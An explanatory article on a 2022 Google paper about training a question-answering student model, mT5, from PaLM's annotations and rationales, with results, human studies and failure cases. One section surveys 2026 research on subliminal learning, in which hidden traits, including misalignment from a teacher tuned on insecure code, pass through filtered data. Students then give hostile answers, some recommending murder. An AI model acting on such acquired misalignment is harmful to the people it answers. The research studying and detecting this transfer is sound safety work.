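# "Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers": training a question-answering system to show its evidence

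## Explaining answers drawn from a text: the problem in 2022

*Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* is a paper about question-answering systems that show the evidence for their answers. Jacob Eisenstein, Daniel Andor, Bernd Bohnet, Michael Collins and David Mimno of Google Research wrote it, posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 5 October 2022, and last revised it in April 2024. They presented it as a poster in December 2022 at the *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The workshop's organisers reviewed submissions double-blind but, under their *Call for Papers* (2022), treated accepted papers as non-archival.

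The explanations available in 2022 for answers drawn from a text tended to be easy to check or easy to read, but seldom both. "Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers" responds to this problem with a system that takes a question and a passage, adds short bracketed notes to the passage to say what its pronouns and similar phrases refer to, selects one stretch of the annotated text, and answers from that stretch alone. The system learned to do this from the output of a much larger language model whose own explanations the authors did not trust.

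### Answering from a supplied passage

In open-book question answering, a system receives a question and a passage and must find the answer in the passage. Someone has already chosen the right document, so the system does not search for one. Eisenstein and colleagues used two English datasets of this kind, SQuAD and QuoRef, both built from Wikipedia.

To build the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers read paragraphs, write up to five questions on each, and highlight the answers. This gave 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. Every answer is a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. For example, one paragraph defines precipitation as a product of condensation that "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". Most of the questions can likewise be answered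 from a single sentence. When Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 of them by hand, only 13.6% required a reader to combine sentences or trace a pronoun back to an earlier sentence.

QuoRef consists mostly of the harder sort. Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Quoref*, asked crowdworkers to find two expressions in a paragraph that refer to the same thing, a relation linguists call coreference, and to write a question whose answer depends on connecting them. For instance, a paragraph on Byzantine pastimes introduces a game called tzykanion, describes its Persian origins in a sentence, and then continues that Emperor Basil I "excelled at it". The question asks for the name of the game. To keep out questions whose wording gave away the answer, the researchers let workers submit only questions that a language model trained on SQuAD got wrong. The dataset holds more than 24,000 questions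 on about 4,700 paragraphs. In a sample of 100, Dasigi and colleagues judged that 78% could not be answered without working out who or what some phrase referred to.

Researchers score answers on both datasets with the same two measures. Exact match gives a point only if the system's answer is identical to the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The scoring program first strips punctuation and articles, then treats each answer as an unordered bag of words. Precision is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that the system produced, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R).

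Suppose the reference answer is "Astarte" and the system answers "the goddess Astarte". Scoring ignores "the", and one of the two remaining words matches, so precision is 0.5. The answer contains the whole reference, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest-scoring match counts, and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

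Neither measure captures how a system reached its answer, and there is direct evidence from QuoRef that this matters. Dasigi and colleagues trained models on the paragraphs without the questions. One of them still reached an F1 of 29 on the test set, mostly by naming whatever the paragraph mentioned most often. Models that were given the question seem to have used the same shortcut. Of the development questions that the BERT model answered correctly, 51% had the first or most frequent entity in the paragraph as their answer, compared with 12% of those it got wrong. Someone who sees only the answer "Astarte" cannot tell whether the system worked it out from the text or guessed the main character.

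### Evidence copied from the passage

A rationale is the text that a system offers as the reason for its answer. The simplest kind, called an extractive rationale or mask, is a piece of the input with everything else hidden. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) set the standard requirements that the selected text be short, coherent and sufficient for the prediction on its own. Its example is a beer review with a five-star rating for looks, for which the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

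They trained two networks together. A generator assigns each word *t* a value *z*ₜ of 1 (keep) or 0 (hide), and an encoder predicts the rating from the kept words only. The training procedure minimises, on average over sampled selections,

‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where *x* is the review and *y* the true rating. The squared term penalises wrong predictions, the λ₁ term penalises long selections, and the λ₂ term penalises each switch between keeping and hiding, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. Nobody has to mark rationales for training. On beer reviews, about 96% of the words selected for appearance fell in sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance. A baseline that ranked words by the network's attention weights managed 81% with a selection of about the same size.

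A mask has two advantages. A reader can find its words in the source, and the predictor received no other part of the source. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales. They described models that predict from a mask as providing faithful explanations by construction, unlike attention weights, which spread over representations that already mix information from the whole input. For rationales without such a guarantee, they proposed tests that delete part of the input. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability for its own prediction when the rationale is removed. If a model gives its label a probability of 0.9 on the full text and 0.3 without the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and the rationale evidently mattered. Sufficiency tests whether the rationale alone is enough to support the prediction.

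Selected words make a poor explanation when their meaning depends on the surrounding text. Eisenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a passage on the Phoenician god Eshmun, in which the sentence about who revived him is "The grieving goddess revived Eshmun". The sentence doesn't name Astarte, so a user who sees only this sentence cannot confirm the answer "Astarte". A predictor that sees only this sentence can do no better than "the goddess", unless it guesses or remembers the myth from its training data. Extending the span backwards to include the name would give the user more to read. This problem is occasional in SQuAD but affects most of the data in QuoRef, whose questions are built around phrases like "the grieving goddess".

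### Explanations in the model's own words

A system can avoid the problem by writing its explanation instead of copying it from the text. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) call such explanations "free-text" and describe them as more expressive than extracts and generally more readable. Their example is a pair of sentences that a system should label as contradictory, one about a white dog running on a track and the other about a white dog running around its yard. An extract can only highlight words in the two sentences, while a free-text explanation can add the fact that explains the contradiction: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

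By 2022 large language models could write such text with very little instruction. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples in the prompt, each with the intermediate steps written out before the answer. For example, if Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, the steps are that 2 cans of 3 are 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes similar steps for a new problem. With eight examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model set a new record on a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The gain vanished when the model wrote the steps after the answer, so the steps did contribute to the answer. When the researchers read 50 chains behind correct answers from another model, LaMDA, 48 were sound. They called the chain an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but left open what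 computation supports an answer.

Arithmetic is a favourable case, however. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, ran similar prompts on tasks that require reading a text. They checked whether each explanation was true to the passage and whether it entailed the answer, meaning that the answer follows if the explanation is true. An explanation can pass either check and fail the other. In one example, when asked how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has, the model correctly identified the manga as "Seito Shokun!" but gave it 64 chapters, the passage's figure for a different title, instead of 24. In another, the model correctly stated that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but wrongly concluded that Atzerodt was older.

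These errors were common. On a synthetic dataset in which every correct explanation is two sentences from the passage, OpenAI's InstructGPT gave its explanation before its answer. The explanation was true to the passage 73% of the time and entailed the answer 65% of the time. A stronger model, text-davinci-002, reached 92% and 85%. On a harder set of questions that Ye and Durrett checked by hand, 80% of InstructGPT's explanations were true to the passage and 91% fitted the answer. They worried most about false explanations that fitted the answer, because these can persuade a user to accept that answer. They also found the flaws useful, because an explanation that departed from the passage was usually a sign that the answer was wrong too.

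### Plausible is not the same as faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept conflating an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, with its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation unrelated to how the model reached it, may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

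Human ratings therefore cannot establish faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither can experiments in which explanations help people perform a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning. They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, and want researchers to measure how faithful each one is.

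They were also wary of methods described as interpretable by design, a claim they thought still needed testing. The same caution applies to masks. Hiding the rest of the passage guarantees that the answer did not come from there, but the predictor can still use what it learned in pretraining. If a model shown only "The grieving goddess revived Eshmun" answers "Astarte", it has used something other than its stated evidence, and the mask will not reveal this.

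Still, a pipeline, in which one step selects the evidence and a separate step sees only that evidence, gives a firmer guarantee than asking a model to explain its own answer. A pipeline could also use a free-text explanation as its middle step, so that the answer is determined by text people can read. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) found that pipelines do well on tasks that resemble looking something up, but less well on tasks such as commonsense reasoning, where the rationale has to be free text. Even where accuracy holds up, a free-text middle step doesn't ensure that the passage supports the explanation, which could still include an unsupported claim like the 64 chapters.

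### Making a sentence stand alone

A more limited repair is to keep the original sentence and add only what it needs to make sense elsewhere. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) had named and defined this task in *Decontextualization*, which Michael Collins also co-wrote. Given a sentence *s* and its context *c* (the sentences before it), a new sentence *s′* is a valid decontextualization of *s* if a reader can interpret *s′* without any context, and if *s′* read that way has the same truth-conditional meaning as *s* has in *c*. A sentence's truth-conditional meaning is, roughly, what would have to be the case for it to be true.

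Their example comes from an article on Croatia at the football World Cup. The sentence opens "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" and adds that France beat them 4-2. A reader who sees only that sentence can't tell who "they" are or which competition it describes, so the rewritten sentence begins with the Croatia national football team's best result thus far in the FIFA World Cup. If someone had asked whether Croatia ever won the tournament, the original sentence would also have suggested that it had not. Under the definition, the rewritten sentence has to preserve only the literal content, not such hints.

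Sentences often need editing before they can stand alone, at least on Wikipedia. In the training data that Choi and colleagues collected, 31% of sentences could stand alone as they were, 60% could after small edits, and annotators gave up on the remaining 9%. News and fiction proved considerably harder in a pilot study. The work was also slow, taking annotators an average of four minutes per sentence, or about 750 hours for the 11,290 training examples.

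Labour on that scale was normal for the field. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that people had written or marked the explanations in more than 90% of the datasets they reviewed, and Wei and colleagues gave the cost of good rationales as one reason to prefer prompting over training. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted rationales that make sense on their own, that users can check against the passage, and that are the only part of the passage the system can use when it answers. They also wanted to train the system to produce these rationales using ordinary question-answer pairs and only the few human-written rationales that fit in a prompt as worked examples.

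## How the student is trained from the teacher's output

Ordinary question-answering data contains questions, passages and answers, but no markup or rationales. Eisenstein and colleagues had the teacher, PaLM, write both by giving it examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. They kept the markup and rationales that led to a correct answer and used them to fine-tune the student, a smaller Google model called mT5. Researchers call labels made by a model silver data, to distinguish them from the gold labels that people write.

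### The teacher's three prompts

The first prompt adds the markup, one sentence at a time. It opens with an instruction to rewrite each passage using its context, followed by five handwritten examples. In one, the context is a sentence about Lisa's practical jokes, and the sentence after it becomes "But sometimes she [Lisa] goes too far". Other examples show notes for places, times and events. In the last, a character shouts at somebody the context doesn't identify, so the note is [UNKNOWN].

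For each new sentence, the prompt also includes up to five earlier sentences with their notes already in place. Each note can repeat a name from the notes before it, so a name can still appear in notes far down the passage. Mistakes and omissions can be passed on in the same way. In PaLM's markup of a Wikipedia article on the *Rokeby Venus*, the notes lose the painter's first name partway through and call him only "Velázquez" by the end. Notes can't use information from later sentences, so if a story reveals a character's name in its last line, the earlier notes can't include it. Working sentence by sentence was also slow, so Eisenstein and colleagues used only 12,000 of the SQuAD training questions.

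The second prompt gives the teacher a question and the marked-up passage, and asks for an explanation followed by an answer. The explanation should be a sentence, taken from the passage, that contains the answer. The examples in this prompt are other training questions chosen for their similarity to the current one. Similarity is measured with BM25, a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. The prompt can hold 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which on QuoRef usually leaves room for two or three examples.

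These examples also need rationales. Nobody had written any, so each rationale is the sentence that best matches the question by BM25, among those that contain the gold answer word for word, with or without markup. A question can't serve as an example if no single sentence contains its answer, but the teacher still has to attempt it.

In the third prompt, the teacher answers the question again, using its own rationale instead of the passage. Because rationales are short, about 20 examples fit in the prompt. For the question of who revived Eshmun, the rationale is the sentence that begins "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun".

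A filter then compares both answers with the gold answer and keeps the example only if each has an F1 of at least 0.5. "The goddess Astarte" would pass, but "the goddess" would not. A wrong answer to the second prompt suggests that the teacher misread the passage, while a wrong answer to the third suggests that the rationale leaves out information needed to answer the question.

### The student's three steps

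Eisenstein and colleagues had two reasons to train a student instead of using PaLM's prompts directly. The prompts require many calls to a very large model, and each shows PaLM only a few of the available gold answers, whereas fine-tuning can use many more of them. The student works in three steps:

m = markup(passage)

r = select(question, m)

a = answer(question, r)

Given the Eshmun passage, the markup step adds [Astarte] after "The grieving goddess". The selection step receives the question and the whole marked-up passage, and returns the sentence containing that addition. The answer step receives the question and the sentence, and returns "Astarte". One mT5 model learns all three steps and a fourth task used for comparison.

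| Task | Input | Target in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markup | A sentence and its context | The teacher's markup |
| Selection | Question and marked-up passage | The teacher's rationale |
| Answer | Question and rationale | The gold answer |
| End-to-end | Question and full passage | The gold answer |

The end-to-end task measures how accurate the same kind of model is when it doesn't have to produce a rationale. During training, the selection and answer steps receive the teacher's markup and rationales. When the trained student runs, these steps receive the student's own markup and rationales, so an error in one step carries over into the next.

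Eisenstein and colleagues call the markup "question-neutral" but don't argue for making it before the student sees the question. One good reason for this order is that it keeps the student from tailoring the markup to the question. If the student had the question during markup, it could work out the answer and write it in brackets beside any convenient phrase. The answer step would then copy the answer without using the sentence around it. The order also lets one marked-up passage serve every question about it, though the markup sometimes leaves out a fact that a particular question needs.

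Eisenstein and colleagues call the student "honest" because its answer step receives only the rationale, so no other part of the passage can influence the answer directly, though the answer can still be wrong. They call the teacher "untrusted" because PaLM receives the whole passage with the second prompt, and its answer need not depend on the explanation it has just written.

### What the bottleneck leaves open

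The selection step receives the question and the entire passage, so it may choose an answer first and then pick a span that fits it. Dasigi and colleagues had found that the most prominent entity in a QuoRef paragraph is often the correct answer. A selection step could use that shortcut to choose Astarte and return the sentence in which she sees Eshmun hunting. Given this sentence and a question that asks for a person's name, the answer step might well output "Astarte". That answer would be correct and produced from the rationale, but the rationale doesn't show who revived Eshmun.

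The training procedure does little to discourage this. The rule that supplies example rationales starts from the gold answer and looks for sentences that contain it. The filter keeps any rationale from which PaLM can produce that answer, and the hunting sentence might pass. Both favour spans that lead to the right answer, and these usually support it too, but neither checks that they do.

The answer step can also draw on what mT5 learned in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues acknowledged this and tested for it by swapping the names in passages. The student also generates its markup and rationales as free text, so training encourages it to copy the passage accurately, but the software doesn't enforce this.

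### Does the filter make the teacher safe to learn from?

The filter is better suited to rationales than to markup. Eisenstein and colleagues concede that gold answers constrain the markup only weakly. On QuoRef, PaLM added about two notes per sentence, but an answer may depend on just one note in the passage. The others can be wrong without affecting either of the answers that the filter checks.

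A note can also be correct without being supported by the passage. Suppose PaLM fills in a name from its pretraining data that the passage never gives. The answer is right, so the example passes the filter, and the student learns to add facts that its source doesn't contain. Such a note would be more likely to pass than an honest [UNKNOWN]. But a person could catch the problem by comparing the markup with the passage, and Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that stricter filtering might improve the markup.

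Inspection may not help with every kind of influence. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, showed that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data with no apparent connection to them, an effect they call subliminal learning. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any of the 30,000 completions that weren't correctly formatted numbers and kept a random 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists and asked it to name its favourite animal, using 50 wordings of the question. It named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction produced no comparable shift.

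Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which tends to make a model give hostile or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects, and had this model write numbers too. They also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control students.

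Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues more closely resembles the filtering of PaLM's output. The misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and that a second model classified as free of misalignment. This removed 56% of the teacher's output. Even after both checks, a student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

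Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the student is trained with squared error, and the teacher has moved from the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's output on any input has then changed by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that starts from the same weights and imitates the teacher takes a step proportional to JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that step with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument no longer holds.

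### How robust the effect is

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect but found it uneven. It was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. A student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favored Trump named Trump 78% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for a control student. Yet Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals. Restricting the teacher to single digits generally made transfer stronger, which suggests that a narrow output format does not protect against it.

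*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In its experiments, transfer peaked at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on context. One Qwen student named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt used in its training but only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

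The claim about LoRA has not held up. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size, and the intermediate peak disappeared. After training on 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, however, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

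The effect extends beyond simple preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on number sequences written by that teacher answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none of those with male names.

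### Explanations and defences

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of the mechanism. An instruction to love owls shifts a model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. This shift also changes which numbers the model tends to produce, and a student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it generated data, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. On this account, transfer between different models should be weak because a direction that represents a concept in one model may not represent the same concept in another.

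Existing defences are not yet dependable. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalised the student for departing from its original output probabilities. The penalty was heavy in the first pass through the data and was then gradually reduced. When the student trained on mathematical reasoning filtered for correct answers, the penalty cut the average rise in its probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.32 to 0.85 percentage points. The student still improved by 22.2 points in mathematics, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. Paraphrasing the data and freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently.

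Feng and colleagues found that other penalties have the opposite effect. Limiting the size of the weight changes made transfer stronger. When students learned from selected pairs of preferred and rejected responses, increasing the penalty for departing from the original outputs also made transfer stronger. The timing of the penalty and the kind of training data may explain the difference, but a developer can't assume that keeping a student close to its original weights or outputs will prevent it from picking up hidden traits.

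Another approach is to search the data for a hidden trait before using it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, a method for finding the instruction that best explains a dataset. SALVE first tunes a numerical prompt until a frozen model predicts the data well. It then has the model put this prompt into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. When the data were numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal, the recovered instruction named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 of 20 for the best earlier method. SALVE could sometimes name the trait even when training on the data had not passed it on to the student.

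### Would it pass from PaLM to mT5?

Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between different models. The clear exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, searched more thoroughly and found some transfer between different models. In their experiments with number sequences, when teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Transfer between different models was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text.

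Eisenstein and colleagues trained the student, mT5, on text from the teacher, PaLM, without using PaLM's probabilities. Because the two are different models and were pretrained separately, any subliminal transfer between them would probably be weak, although none of the experiments on subliminal transfer used either model.

That inference is less secure for ordinary language than for numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher that prefers something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes any answer that refers to it. Students from other model families can still acquire the preference from the remaining answers. Follow-up work attributes this to faint traces of meaning that people and language models can often detect when they read the data closely. PaLM's markup is also ordinary language, so the most relevant safeguard may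 be to check the notes themselves against the passage.

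## What the experiments found

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the pipeline with three alternatives: the same student answering end to end from the full passage, a pipeline that selects a span from the original passage without markup, and the teacher. All of these models are from 2022, and newer ones would probably score higher throughout, so the differences between the systems are more informative than the scores.

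### Accuracy

The student in these results is mT5-XXL, the largest version of mT5.

| System | SQuAD exact match | SQuAD F1 | QuoRef exact match | QuoRef F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student, end to end | 83.2 | 92.8 | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| Student pipeline, markup and mask | 82.2 | 91.7 | 68.2 | 74.5 |
| Student pipeline, mask only | 82.2 | 91.7 | 51.9 | 58.9 |
| PaLM, prompted | 73.7 | 86.2 | 57.9 | 66.7 |
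| PaLM, prompted, with markup | 71.9 | 84.9 | 50.6 | 60.0 |

On SQuAD, answering from a rationale lowers the F1 score by about one point. Earlier methods that learned to select rationales without human labels had lost 10 to 20 points on the same dataset. Markup makes no difference to the SQuAD score, which is unsurprising because a single sentence is enough to answer most of the questions.

Markup matters much more on QuoRef. The pipeline scores 26.9 F1 points below the end-to-end model without markup and 11.3 points below it with markup. Markup therefore closes about 58% of the gap, somewhat more than the "almost half" that Eisenstein and colleagues report. The remaining gap is still large, with exact match falling from 80.4 for the end-to-end model to 68.2 for the pipeline with markup, or roughly one fewer exact answer per eight questions.

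The student pipeline also beats its teacher on both datasets, but the comparison favours the student because it learned from far more gold answers. The end-to-end student beats PaLM by even more, so the gold answers probably account for most of the student's advantage.

Markup lowered PaLM's own F1 by 1.3 points on SQuAD and 6.7 on QuoRef. This may be because the notes lengthen each passage, leaving room for fewer examples in the prompt. Wrong or distracting notes could also contribute. Whatever the cause, a model that can read the whole passage needs the notes much less than one that sees a single span.

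### Agreement as a sign of reliability

A system that produces rationales might also help to identify doubtful answers. Eisenstein and colleagues checked whether the end-to-end model was more accurate on questions where the pipeline gave the same answer. On QuoRef the two agreed on 74.2% of questions. The end-to-end model had an F1 of 91.5 on those questions and 69.4 on the rest. On SQuAD they agreed on 86.8%, with F1 scores of 95.3 and 75.8. (The paper's text puts the difference above 20 points on both datasets, but these figures give 19.5 for SQuAD.)

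With markup, the pipeline and the end-to-end model agreed on more answers, but those answers were not noticeably more accurate. On QuoRef, the mask-only pipeline agreed with the end-to-end model on just 57.5% of questions, but the F1 on those questions was 91.3, almost the same as with markup.

However, a developer can get the same warning from the end-to-end model alone, by rejecting answers to which it assigns a probability below some threshold. This worked about as well on SQuAD as checking for agreement, and better on QuoRef. The case for the pipeline therefore depends mainly on whether its rationales are useful to people.

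### Whether rationales helped people judge answers

Eisenstein and colleagues chose 470 QuoRef questions on which the end-to-end, mask-only and markup-and-mask systems all gave the same answer. Half of these answers were correct. Raters read each question, passage and answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. Some raters saw only the plain passage, others also saw the rationale highlighted, and a third group saw both the highlighting and the markup. The researchers collected 18 ratings per question in each condition.

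Without a rationale, raters took a median of 322 seconds to work through a set of five questions. Highlighting alone cut this by 21.2 seconds, and highlighting with markup cut it by 36.2 seconds, or about 11%.

Rationales also made raters more accurate. The gain in log-odds was 0.24 with the mask alone and 0.16 with markup and mask, where log-odds is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*) and *p* is the chance that a rating is right. In a hypothetical case where raters judged 70% of answers correctly without rationales, these gains would raise their accuracy to about 75% and 73%.

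Both kinds of rationale had statistically significant effects on speed and accuracy. Raters with markup were slightly faster and slightly less accurate than raters with masks alone, but neither difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.13 for both).

The study was not well suited to detecting a benefit from markup, though. Raters always had the full passage, so they could look up who "the grieving goddess" was. The sample also included only questions on which all three systems gave the same answer, which excluded every question that the pipeline could answer only with markup. A better test of markup would show raters the rationale without the passage.

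It is also unclear whether rationales made raters too trusting, because the published estimates combine right and wrong answers into a single effect. Raters might have become better at accepting right answers but worse at catching wrong ones, which would matter a lot to anyone using the system to avoid mistakes.

### Whether the rationales support the answers

The bottleneck doesn't guarantee that a rationale supports the answer, so Eisenstein and colleagues tested for support with a separate model trained to recognise entailment. A rationale passed if it entailed the sentence 'The answer to "[question]" is "[predicted answer]"'. For the question of who revived Eshmun, "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun" should pass, while the sentence about Astarte seeing him hunting should fail.

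| Source of the rationale | QuoRef | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student, with markup | 64% | 81% |
| PaLM, with markup | 47% | 76% |
| PaLM, without markup | 36% | 75.5% |

The student's rationales were more consistent with its answers than PaLM's were, which is why Eisenstein and colleagues call the student honest. The bottleneck is one plausible cause, since PaLM could answer from parts of the passage that its explanation left out. But the student also learned only from rationales that had passed the filter, which would have improved consistency even without a bottleneck, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

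The student's rationale failed the test for 36% of QuoRef questions. Some of these failures may be the entailment model's mistakes, because its training data contained no bracketed notes. When the researchers paired answers with rationales from other questions, the model classified less than 1% of the pairs as entailment. But those pairs are easy to reject, so the result is weak evidence of how the model handles a near miss like the hunting sentence.

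To check a rationale, a reader also needs to find it in the source. About 92% of the student's rationales on QuoRef, and 91% on SQuAD, were unbroken stretches of the marked-up passage, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. The rationales were also shorter than the passages by a factor of 7.9 on QuoRef and 4.5 on SQuAD. Simple string matching would detect any rationale the student had not copied exactly, so a deployed system could reject it or warn the user.

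The markup step mostly left the original text unchanged. In over 96% of sentences, deleting the notes restored the original wording. Errors add up over a long text, so this held for every sentence in only 73% of QuoRef passages and 85% of SQuAD passages. Most errors were small, such as a missing full stop. In another case, the student moved a name from the text into a note, so that "As a schoolboy Saint-Saëns was outstanding" became "As a schoolboy [Charles-Camille Saint-Saëns] was outstanding".

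### Whether the answers came from memory

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the student relied on its pretraining by replacing names in the SQuAD passages and gold answers with other names of the same broad type. For example, Winston Churchill became Patti Smith, and AT&T became the New York Knicks. A model that answered from memory would tend to give the original name and lose points.

All the models, including the end-to-end one, lost 3 to 4 F1 points, while exact match stayed about the same. Some replacements made passages ungrammatical, which could itself cause errors. The researchers reasonably concluded that the models relied mainly on the passage, but the drop in F1 doesn't measure how many of the new errors came from memory.

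The method they adapted includes a more direct measure. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and swapped the answer in the passage. They then counted how often the model gave the original answer (*p*ₒ) and how often it gave the substitute (*p*ₛ). The memorization ratio is

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

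Suppose two models each give the substitute for 85 questions out of 100. On the other 15, the first model gives the original name 2 times and an unrelated answer 13 times, while the second gives the original name 13 times and an unrelated answer 2 times. Their exact-match scores fall by the same amount, but their memorization ratios are 0.02 and 0.13.

Memory can strongly affect a model's answers. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, a T5 model trained on Google search questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after a swap, and one trained on questions about news gave it up to 75% of the time. Larger models gave the original answer more often. These models had trained on passages found by an automatic search, some of which presumably lacked the answer, and the researchers list the quality of that search among the factors that affect reliance on memory. The mT5 student trained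 on passages that did contain the answer, so it may have relied less on memory.

The swap test also covered only SQuAD. Guessing from memory is a greater risk on QuoRef, where the rationale more often lacks the necessary name.

### How good the notes are

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the markup with the hand-edited Wikipedia sentences from Choi and colleagues' 2021 decontextualization study. They used SARI-add, which calculates precision, recall and F1 only for the words added to a sentence, with people's additions as the reference.

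| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student trained on QuoRef | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| PaLM, 64 billion parameters | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| T5-Base, trained on human edits | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| T5-XXL, trained on human edits | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The student learned from markup that PaLM produced using only five handwritten examples, and it slightly outscored a small model trained on 11,290 human edits. A larger model trained on those edits did considerably better. The teacher's size also mattered a lot, which suggests that the method would have worked poorly with a much smaller teacher.

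These scores look low partly because people disagree about what to add. In *Get the Gist?*, Kane and Schubert (2023) compared human edits with those of other annotators on 1,000 items from the same test set and found an F1 of 0.55. Their system, which prompted GPT-3.5 with 20 examples, reached 0.31. When two of the researchers reviewed 100 of its sentences, they judged about 75% to be valid, compared with 88% of the human versions. A system can therefore score around 0.3 and still write mostly usable sentences. The student's low recall is still a concern, because a missing note can leave the answer step without a fact it needs.

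### Where the pipeline failed

On both datasets, the most common source of wrong answers was a rationale that did not contain the right answer. Sometimes the student selected the wrong sentence. For example, when asked which entity has a monopoly on initiating legislation in the European Union, it selected a sentence about Parliament's power to censure the Commission instead of the one stating that the Commission has the monopoly.

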